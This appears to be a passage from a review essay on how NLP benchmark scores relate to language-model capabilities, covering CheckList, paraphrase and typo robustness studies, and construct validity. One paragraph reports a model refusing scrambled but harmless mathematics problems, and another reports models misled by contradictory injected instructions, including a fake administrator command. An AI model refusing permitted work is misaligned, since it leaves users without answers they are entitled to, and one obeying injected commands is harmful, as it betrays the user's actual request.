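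The items in the last two rows come from templates, so their percentages need more careful interpretation. A template can produce hundreds of sentences that differ only in a name or a job. BERT failed every item in the last row and RoBERTa failed none, which suggests that each model either handles the pattern or doesn't. A 100 percent failure rate on one template is therefore closer to one missed item than to hundreds.

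The published sentiment results also cover only a selection of tests with high failure rates, and some of those tests are unfair. BERT failed 94.6 percent of the tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but it had been trained only on reviews labelled positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues compare the models with each other and not with people, although few readers would have trouble with "before" and "after".

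CheckList's results on negation show how a good average can hide such failures. About 18 percent of the sentences in the development set for SST-2, GLUE's film review task, contain some form of negation, and BERT got 91.5 percent of them right. But it failed 74 percent of CheckList items such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". SST-2 probably rarely included negation that far from the word it reverses.

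The Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model had already tested it heavily, but they discovered many more bugs when they used CheckList in a session of about five hours.

### Failures that disappear after a few training examples

A model may fail a challenge set because it cannot learn the skill or because its training data did not require it. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) tried to tell these causes apart by training a model on a small number of challenge items and then testing it again on both the original and the challenge test sets. If both scores are high, the original training data probably had a gap. If the challenge score stays low, the weakness probably lies in the model. A drop in the original score suggests that behavior that scores well on one dataset does not score well on the other.

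"Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference" tested models that predate BERT. Some of the test items were MNLI examples with an irrelevant phrase added to the hypothesis, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". The first phrase is meant to exploit a model's reliance on word overlap, and the second its reliance on negation words.

| Challenge | Effect on the gap between the two scores | Effect on the original score |
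|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase in the hypothesis | One model closed over 90% with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Spelling errors | Little change | Little change |
| Reasoning about numbers | One model closed all of it with 100 examples | Fell substantially |
| Jia and Liang's added sentences | BiDAF closed over 60% with 400 examples | Fell by about 7% |

The irrelevant phrases had caused the models to make errors, but training on 100 examples, less than 0.03 percent of MNLI's training set, nearly eliminated those errors. McCoy and colleagues similarly found that extra training items raised BERT's score on HANS. These results show that the models could learn to ignore the phrase, but the original score was still misleading because the model that earned it had not yet learned to do so.

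A closed gap does not prove that a model has acquired the skill, either. 100 sentence pairs are too few to teach arithmetic, and the challenge set had shortcuts of its own. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80 percent of the number items. For example, 35 percent of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those had the label "neutral".

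Jia and Liang had already found a model taking such a shortcut. After they retrained BiDAF with misleading sentences in its training passages, its F1 rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on their test that used the most damaging added sentence. But when they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

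Later pretrained models showed the same trade-off. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), researchers trained RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples from a task that requires drawing inferences from tables. Its scores rose on altered test items but fell on the original tests.

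## Whether larger and instruction-tuned models closed the gap

Added sentences and altered names caused errors in systems that soon went out of date, but researchers kept citing those failures as if they were current. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, called this underclaiming, which means implying that the best systems can do less than they can. The main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, which added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages. The models it tested predated BERT, yet Linzen's 2020 paper, among others, cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

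Bowman collected F1 scores for newer models on the same altered passages. The last row adds the human scores that Jia and Liang measured.

| | Original passages | Worst added sentence | Gap | Random added sentence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 42 | 50 | 31 |
| BERT, smaller version (2018) | 87 | 64 | 23 | 72 | 15 |
| XLNet, smaller version (2019) | 89 | 69 | 20 | 77 | 12 |
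| People | 93 | 80 | 13 | 89 | 3 |

The gap is the score on the original items minus the score on the rewritten items. It can change independently of the score on the rewritten items, which rose by 30 points between ReasoNet and XLNet while the gap fell by 22. The gap can even widen when a model improves on both versions of a test.

The gap is also a net figure. If each item has one rewritten version, then

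$$s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{rewritten}} = q_{\text{lost}} - q_{\text{gained}}$$

where $q_{\text{lost}}$ is the share of items that go from right to wrong and $q_{\text{gained}}$ the share that go from wrong to right. A model that loses 12 percent of the items and gains 10 percent has a gap of only 2 points, although 22 percent of its results changed. Such gains are common, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which found many cases of models failing a question in its original wording and then answering a paraphrase correctly. Memorised test items cannot explain those cases, so a lower score on reworded questions is not by itself proof of contamination.

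Bowman traced part of the underclaiming to slow publication. In a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference, five studied only BERT and none studied a model released after summer 2019. The median lag between a model's release and publication of the analysis was nearly three years. Anyone reviewing that literature would compare the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. For example, BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun task, while DeBERTa scored 96 percent.

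### Newer models on the old tests

Natural language inference (NLI) looked hard for general-purpose models at first. In 2020, GPT-3's developers reported low scores on part of ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. No other major language model release had reported an NLI score by the time *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) returned to NLI tests with three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and three models from Mistral.

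All six models were base models, which have had only pretraining, without the further training to follow written requests that instruction-tuned models receive. They did poorly on four of the five benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples. One example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters (internal weights), far outscored a fine-tuned BERT on ANLI's third and hardest round but still scored below 70 percent.

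Size made a clear difference. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the same 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 70-billion-parameter model overtook BERT after about 500 billion tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter model never got above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI.

They then read 40 of the MNLI items that the largest Llama had got wrong and found room for interpretation in every one. One premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people in an earlier study. On another item, 66 of 100 people chose the model's answer rather than the official label.

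People who look for ambiguity in a model's errors tend to find it, so it would have helped to read 40 of its correct answers in the same way. In a more objective check, the researchers replaced the official labels on about 1,500 MNLI items with the majority view of 100 people. This changed 32 percent of the labels and raised the model's score from 64.0 to 69.7 percent. These items are harder than average, so both scores understate the model's accuracy on MNLI as a whole.

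The most recent scores come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who tested models on intact items as well as items with words removed. The ANLI column averages all three rounds, so it can't be compared with Llama's score on the third round.

| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
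| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |

Grok has the best ANLI score and the worst MNLI score in the table. Its low MNLI score is probably not due to hard sentences, since it scored 98.2 percent on the new items in MNLI's style. Those items were easier and all had undisputed labels, but a difference of 26 points also suggests that Grok applies the label "neutral" differently from MNLI's annotators. RoBERTa learned the annotators' labelling habits from hundreds of thousands of examples.

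ANLI may have the same problem, and its method of collection could make it worse. Bowman pointed out that people who search for items a model gets "wrong" will also find items on which careful readers disagree. So although 77.9 percent is a large improvement on RoBERTa's 56.1, it is unclear how far it falls short of a careful reader's score.

HANS has clearer labels because its items come from grammatical templates. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 82 percent on it, above the crowdworkers' average but well below the linguists'.

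### Paraphrases

Researchers now measure the gap directly by rewriting the items of a popular benchmark and running the same models on both versions. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They left the answer options unchanged and tested 34 models, which had to reply with only the number of an option.

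When given six wordings of each question, the average model gave more than one answer to between 15 and 30 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The researchers also simulated 1,000 tests by picking one wording of each question at random. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects from history to law, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the middle half of these simulated tests. The researchers concluded that benchmarks overstate what models can do.

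The count of 28 models that lost points does not measure the size of their losses. With about 14,000 test questions, the effects of random wording choices nearly cancel out. If a fifth of the questions changed between right and wrong depending on the wording, the middle half of the simulated scores would span only about a quarter of a point, so even a trivial drop would put a model among the 28.

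Another weakness is that nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragments, even though one of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks for the best ending to an unfinished text. Lunardi and colleagues defend the paraphrases by showing that models gave more distinct answers as wordings were added. But adding a wording can never lower the number of distinct answers, and bad paraphrases would raise it too.

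Their results on size are more useful. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller ones. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24 percent, as they would if each always picked the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent but useless. One of them was the base version of Mistral Nemo, whose instruction-tuned version averaged 63 percent. Instruction tuning can therefore greatly raise scores on a test like this, but this comparison is little evidence of its effect on the gap, because the base version's score had little room to fall.

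*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using several kinds of edit to the questions. Word-level edits include typos, misplaced spaces and deleted function words. Padding adds quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the question. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. The table gives each model's drop in percentage points under the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

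| Model | Paraphrase | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.18 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.01 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 |
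| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 |

Paraphrasing barely lowered scores, if at all, for seven of the eight models, even though these figures use the worst of three types of paraphrase. GPT-5 lost almost 6 points. It ran with minimal reasoning, so Romanou and colleagues treat its scores as a lower bound. Minimal reasoning can't fully explain the drop, because Claude also answered without reasoning first and lost 0.38 points.

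This result is compatible with that of Lunardi and colleagues, who counted any model whose score dropped at all. A drop of half a point would be consistent with both. Many of the models they tested were also small.

Results may also depend on who or what writes the paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote those in Brittlebench, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that a language model's rewording might make a question easier by making its language more standard. But Lunardi and colleagues also used a GPT model, and scores still fell. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing* (2026) paraphrased the answer options instead of the questions, first with Claude and then with Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5, and the pattern of results stayed the same. Paraphrases written by people might be harder than any of these.

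In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) measured consistency by how much a model's accuracy on each question varied among three wordings, the original and one paraphrase each from Gemini and Claude. On general knowledge, the average standard deviation was 22 points for the smallest Llama 3.1, 11 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 10 for the largest. (Choi reports these figures on a logarithmic scale.) On mathematics, the averages for the same three models were 26, 12 and 7.

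Choi kept only questions that the smallest Llama had answered inconsistently, so that model's figures are unfairly bad, and all the figures describe unusually troublesome questions. Of the other two models, the larger did better on mathematics but hardly any better on general knowledge.

Paraphrasing also seems to have little effect on questions of judgement. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) posed dilemmas, such as one about a dog and a watercolour painting caught in the rain, and reworded 262 of them. The rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in whom or what four models put first. These questions have no right answer, so the result concerns only consistency.

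### Variance and rankings

Brittlebench's best-known figures make models look more brittle than its table of drops does. One is that rewrites account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. To get this number, Romanou and colleagues scored each item as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) under every edit and split the variance in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

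$V_{\text{item}}$ reflects differences between items a model usually gets right and items it usually gets wrong, while $V_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects changes in whether it gets the same item right from one version to the next. If a model gets item $i$ right in a share $p_i$ of its versions, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all items. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ divided by the total.

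Two imaginary models each answer half the versions of 20 percent of the items correctly. On every other item, each model's result is the same across all versions.

| | Always right | Always wrong | Accuracy | Total variance | $V_{\text{prompt}}$ | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80% | 0% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 56% |
| Weak model | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% |

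The two models are equally sensitive to wording, but the strong one has almost three times the brittleness score because there are no items it always gets wrong. The score therefore tends to rise as a benchmark gets easier for the models. Romanou and colleagues found that more than half of the variance on MMLU came from the edits, and they similarly attribute this to saturation rather than to a flaw in the benchmark.

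The other figure is that a single type of edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in 63 percent of cases. Lunardi and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings were stable. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2D}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ the number that change order. All their τ values were above 0.9. But 34 models form 561 pairs, so τ can be 0.9 even when 28 pairs are reversed. Romanou and colleagues count a ranking as changed if even one pair among six models swaps places.

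The two studies also differed in what they compared. Lunardi and colleagues tested models whose average scores ranged from 24 to 87 percent, and no paraphrase will reverse a difference of 60 points. In Brittlebench, adding quotation marks and blank lines around the question changed the rankings most, lowering some models' scores by 20 points and others' by almost nothing. The results suggest that a benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones in any reasonable wording, but that a lead of a point or two may depend on the formatting.

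### Typing errors

Word-level edits lowered every model's score in Brittlebench by at least 6 points, and size helped only slightly. Qwen's loss fell from 9.3 to 7.5 points as the model grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters. These losses are from the most damaging word-level edit, though, and ordinary typos can do less damage. On MMLU, typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2 points.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, studied typos more closely. They misspelled 10 percent of the words, either by replacing one letter with a neighbouring key ("expkains") or by swapping two letters ("meltde"). The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks: yes/no reading questions, physical common sense, text continuation and school mathematics.

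| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Filler such as "um" had almost no effect on the open-weight models, so longer prompts were not the problem. Zhu and colleagues attribute the errors to how text is split into tokens. A common word is usually one familiar token, while a misspelled word becomes several unusual ones. Substituting words that sound alike, as speech recognition software might, leaves the words whole, and it barely lowered the accuracy of a larger Llama model. But splitting words is not always harmful. Mistakes typical of scanned text split more words than swapped letters did, yet they lowered the same model's accuracy on mathematics much less.

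Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points from neighbouring-key typos with reasoning switched off and 14.7 with it switched on. They tested this model on only 100 items per benchmark, and by a rough calculation the difference is about two standard errors, so it may be partly chance.

Their results for GPT-4o on school mathematics show why the gap needs to be read alongside the absolute scores. When the model had to answer immediately, it scored 42 percent on clean problems and 40 percent on problems with swapped letters. When it could write out its steps, it scored 90 and 70 percent. Writing out the steps widened the gap from 2 points to 20, but it also raised the score on problems with swapped letters by 30 points.

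A more serious problem with the mathematics results is that the typos could land on numbers. In a sample of problems that the open-weight models had solved without typos, 77 percent of the answers became wrong when a typo hit a number, compared with 33 percent otherwise. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, which makes it a different problem with a different answer. Zhu and colleagues note that nothing in the altered text reveals the original number. A person would get these items "wrong" too, so they are not evidence of brittleness.

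Golsefid (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* by rejecting any rewrite that changed the quantities. The study expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests of increasing severity. In the scores below, heavily altered items count more than lightly altered ones.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Typing noise | Formatting | Irrelevant sentences |
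|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 81.2 | 68.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

Typing errors in school mathematics problems did not lower the score of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when the numbers were left intact, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than a point. The smallest model, Phi-4-mini, lost 25 points. School mathematics is easy for the stronger models, which may help them tolerate some errors.

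Damaged numbers can't explain all the losses Zhu and colleagues found. Even with reasoning off, GPT-5.4 lost 16 points on physical common sense when the questions contained neighbouring-key typos, and few of those questions depend on a number. Some of the gap on typing errors is therefore probably real, but how much is uncertain without people's scores on the same misspelled questions.

### Text that has to be decoded

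In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the words, wrote the text back and forth across a grid, or interleaved two problems letter by letter. They explained the disguise in the prompt for every type except one, in which they inserted "not not" before words. A program could undo each disguise exactly, so no information was lost.

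GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, lost 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Open-weight models lost as much as 53 percent. Gemini scored 99 percent on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 percent when it ran up and down the columns. The same change lowered an open-weight Qwen model's score from 16 percent to about 1 percent.

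Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. A refusal is a failure for the user, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't read or solve the problem.

These disguises change the problems much more than the small rewrites in the original argument did. A person would need pen and paper to undo them, and a model that decodes a problem incorrectly fails before it reaches the mathematics. The open-weight models were also limited to 32,000 tokens, and running out counted as a wrong answer. Their losses are therefore weak evidence about how they handle ordinary changes of wording. GPT-5.4's success is more informative, because a model that depended on a problem's familiar wording should have failed here. Yet the same model lost accuracy when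 problems contained typos. One likely reason is that a typo can destroy information without warning, while every disguise was reversible and came with instructions.

### Contradictory instructions and impossible questions

Golsefid's study also included two harder kinds of change. In one, the problem stayed the same but the prompt then contradicted it, with instructions ranging from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a supposed command from an administrator. Scores fell to 87.1 for o4-mini and 74.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, far below their scores on noisy or reformatted problems.

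This weakness may be partly a product of instruction tuning. BERT could only label a text or pick out a phrase, so it could not carry out a command in the text. An instruction-tuned model has learned to follow commands. Ignoring the added command may also not always be right, since a user might mean it.

The other change made the question unanswerable, and the right response was to point this out. This tests overstability, as SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions do. All four models flagged missing essential information in 92 to 95 percent of cases, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged impossible premises in only 7 or 8 percent. They usually did the arithmetic and returned a number.

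The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this, but the models still objected to missing information under the same prompt. Plausibly, models notice more readily when they can't do a calculation than when the calculation makes no sense. A language model graded these responses, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human ones.

### How much of the gap remains

The newer studies also lag behind current models. Brittlebench appeared in October 2026 and tested a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. Developers have since replaced GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with newer models. This lag is shorter than the two or three years Bowman counted, but models have been improving faster. Citing Brittlebench as proof that today's best models lose 6 points to misplaced spaces and typos would repeat the mistake Bowman described.

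The third step of the argument was that small rewrites caused errors in the systems with the record scores. Whether this also holds for later models depends on the kind of rewrite. Paraphrasing now lowers most strong models' scores by a point or two at most, too little to support a claim that the scores greatly overstate their ability. Typing errors lower scores more, although some of them would mislead people as well. Even o4-mini, which rewording had barely affected, failed when given impossible premises, so edits that should change the answer may now be a better test than edits that should not.

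## From a test score to a capability

A test score records how a model performed on particular items under particular conditions. The argument about benchmarks concerns what models *can* do, and inferring that from a score requires further assumptions.

### Capability and performance

Cognitive scientists have separated competence from performance since the linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may know the material and still fail.

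A capability is closer to competence than to performance. A simple but too generous definition is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt and enough room to write out its reasoning. This explains why GPT-4o's low score on school mathematics, when it had to answer immediately, was a poor measure of its ability. But a model that had memorised the answers to a test would also meet the definition.

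Philosophers often define a person's ability to do something as whether they would succeed if they tried. A similar definition works for models without assuming that they have intentions. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task.

Edits to the input can test such an explanation. A model that is really adding 18 and 25 should change its answer when 18 becomes 19, and keep it when the word "plus" replaces the sign. Researchers use the same two kinds of edit to find overstability and oversensitivity. Brittleness tests therefore help to establish what a model was doing when it got an item right, as well as finding errors. BERT labelled most HANS items "entailment" whether or not the sentence structure supported it. Word matching explains that pattern better than an ability to judge entailment does,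 so BERT's correct answers on those items are poor evidence of that ability.

The definition makes capabilities easier to prove than to rule out. One set of conditions that works is enough to show that a model has a capability, but nobody can try every set that might work. A longer prompt changes only the conditions, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it makes sense to treat the BERT that passed HANS after extra training as a different model from the one that failed. The original lacked the capability, although the same design could acquire it.

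*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over a group of structurally similar items, a more practical definition for developers deciding what to train next. A single wrong answer is not enough to diagnose a weakness, since the cause may be ambiguous wording, randomness in the model's output, or a fault in the software that extracts the answer. But a shortcut also produces a consistent pattern, so this definition works only if testers group the items in a way that separates the shortcut from the skill, as HANS does.

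### Errors that people make too

Step 2 of the argument, that small rewrites do not confuse a competent reader, holds for only some kinds of rewrite, as Dyrmishi and colleagues found. And people who make mistakes don't always lack the skill. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that English speakers struggle with "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked" because they run out of working memory, although they know the grammar it uses.

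Firestone, a psychologist, argues that comparisons between people and machines should equalise such constraints or allow for them. Image classifiers, for example, have to choose from a fixed list of labels. They confidently label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which looks bizarre. But when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

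Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar case in language. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

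This kind of reasoning could excuse any failure, so it needs a check. One dispute concerns letter puzzles in which ABC becomes ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw models' scores fall, and took this as evidence that the models had no general skill at analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Testers can investigate whether counting is the obstacle by giving models such a tool.

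Removing an obstacle can also help confirm that a skill is missing. Chimpanzees might have failed to learn English only because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone notes that this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

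By this standard, some rewrites are much better evidence than others. Typing errors split familiar words into unusual tokens, a problem human readers don't face in the same form, so the resulting mistakes are weak evidence about whether a model understands the original sentence. Jia and Liang's added sentences are better evidence, because reading comprehension includes telling similar statements apart, and people who read the same passages lost far fewer points.

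Step 2 therefore needs to be narrower. If an edit barely affects careful readers under similar conditions, and handling the edit is part of the skill, then a model's failure is evidence that it lacks that part of the skill. Unless both are true, the failure may show only that the model reads differently from people.

A model isn't defective just because it reads differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike ours can't amount to real competence. A network might add numbers with an algorithm that no person uses and still be competent at addition. A table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it can't handle a new sum. BERT's word matching was a problem because it gave wrong answers on simple sentences, and it would have been a problem even if people read the same way.

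Critics can also score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against this habit, which it calls "anthropofabulation". On HANS, linguists got nearly everything right but crowdworkers scored well below them, so a critic who expected near-perfect scores from any competent reader would have set the human standard too high.

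### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the gap between scores and abilities long before computer scientists did. Reading ability, like anxiety or intelligence, is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly. In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) built on that work to develop the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure.

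Cronbach and Meehl defined an attribute by its expected relations to other attributes and to behaviour, which they called a nomological network. If scores on a reading test show the relations the theory predicts, that supports the test. They gave more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to predictions about similar ones. By that standard, high scores on SNLI and MNLI support each other only weakly, because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both by the same method and left some of the same cues.

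The test theorists Samuel Messick, writing in 1989, and Michael Kane, writing later, shifted the focus of validity from the test to the interpretation of its scores. On their view, "SQuAD is valid" is an incomplete claim. SQuAD may be a valid basis for comparing systems that extract phrases from Wikipedia, but not for concluding that a system reads as well as a person. Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this approach into a procedure for machine learning. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

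A test can fail to measure an ability by leaving out part of it, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation, or by rewarding something else. The original SQuAD did both. It had no unanswerable questions, so it never tested whether a system would abstain when the passage held no answer, and it rewarded picking any phrase that seemed related to the question. SNLI rewarded the use of cues in the hypothesis. Adding new kinds of items can fix an omission, but it doesn't remove cues from the existing items.

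### Four links from answers to understanding

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of an argument from a test score to a bridge with several spans, which can collapse if a single span is weak. The argument from a high score on SQuAD or MNLI to the conclusion that a system understands language depends on four steps.

| Link | What it requires | SQuAD | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the answers to the score | A sound answer key and scoring rule | Mostly held, apart from quibbles over where phrases end | Weaker, because many labels are open to dispute |
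| From the score to new items of the same kind | Enough test items, fairly drawn and independent of the model | Held, with an average difference of 1.5 F1 points on new Wikipedia questions | Probably held for the average, but not for rare constructions |
| From those items to the whole task | Similar results on other texts and other kinds of item | Broke for absolute scores, with F1 down by 17.4 points on Amazon reviews | Broke, with BERT at 4 to 16 percent where word overlap misled it |
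| From the task to "language understanding" | A task that covers what understanding involves | Never established | Never established |

The first link can fail even when every label is right, because a score discards most of what a model produced. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines transcripts, the full records of models' work on test items, from saturated benchmarks. It finds that information about the models' capabilities remains throughout the transcripts, although in some subject areas the models' reasoning and tool use were informative and their messages were not. Some saturation therefore occurs because scoring loses information, and a better way of judging the same answers could recover part of it.

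Separating the links also clarifies step 5 of the argument, which attributes the overstated progress to fixed test sets. Keeping a test set unchanged mainly risks breaking the second link, which held on SQuAD. The problem was in the third link, which the statistical guarantee for i.i.d. items does not cover.

### What "general" understanding would cover

GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) asks what general understanding would have to include, and sorts the uses of language by how interactive they are and how much context the participants share. The basic case is face-to-face conversation between people who know each other. Standard benchmarks were all at the opposite extreme, with self-contained text and no chance to ask what the writer meant.

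Even reading draws on several kinds of knowledge. One SuperGLUE item says that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of styrofoam". To work out that "it" is the table, a reader needs grammar, some knowledge of materials and a mental model of the collision. Conversation also requires keeping track of what the other person believes, noticing misunderstandings and repairing them. A model could do well on every GLUE task without doing any of these last three things.

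Schlangen also distinguishes between treating an answer as a symptom of some inner state, as in a test, and treating it as a commitment, as people also do in ordinary life. When an answer is a commitment, the listener can ask for reasons and hold somebody responsible if the reasons are bad. More accurate answers don't settle who, if anyone, is responsible for them.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue more broadly that GLUE, SuperGLUE and ImageNet are arbitrary collections presented as general tests. Their title refers to a children's book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose rooms are arbitrary and whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The organisers of the language benchmarks chose from tasks that colleagues had proposed, partly on practical grounds such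 as licensing, rather than by working from a theory of what understanding requires. These benchmarks test little of how context affects meaning, cover only English, and mix knowledge of the language with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit.

Raji and colleagues also object to how people used the scores. In January 2021, Microsoft described DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result as "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability and that adding tasks would not help. They would keep benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities with other methods, such as systematic test suites and error analysis.

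The case against GLUE is convincing, but being finite doesn't by itself disqualify a test. A driving test covers only a few roads, yet it supports a claim about how somebody will drive on others, because examiners know roughly what driving involves and people who can manage a junction in one town can usually manage one in the next. GLUE's makers had no comparable knowledge of what language use involves to guide their choice of tasks. HANS also showed that a model can have one skill while lacking another that usually accompanies it in people.

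### Form and meaning

Some critics deny that a language model could understand language, however well it scored. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the observable side of language, such as the letters in a text. The paper defines meaning as the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is roughly what somebody is trying to convey by using that form. It argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because the text contains the forms but not the intents.

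The argument depends on whether text carries enough traces of writers' intents for a learner to reconstruct them. People write to describe, persuade and ask, and what they write next often depends on what they meant before. Someone who thinks these patterns are rich enough to reveal intent will reject the argument, as will someone who thinks much of meaning consists in relations among words.

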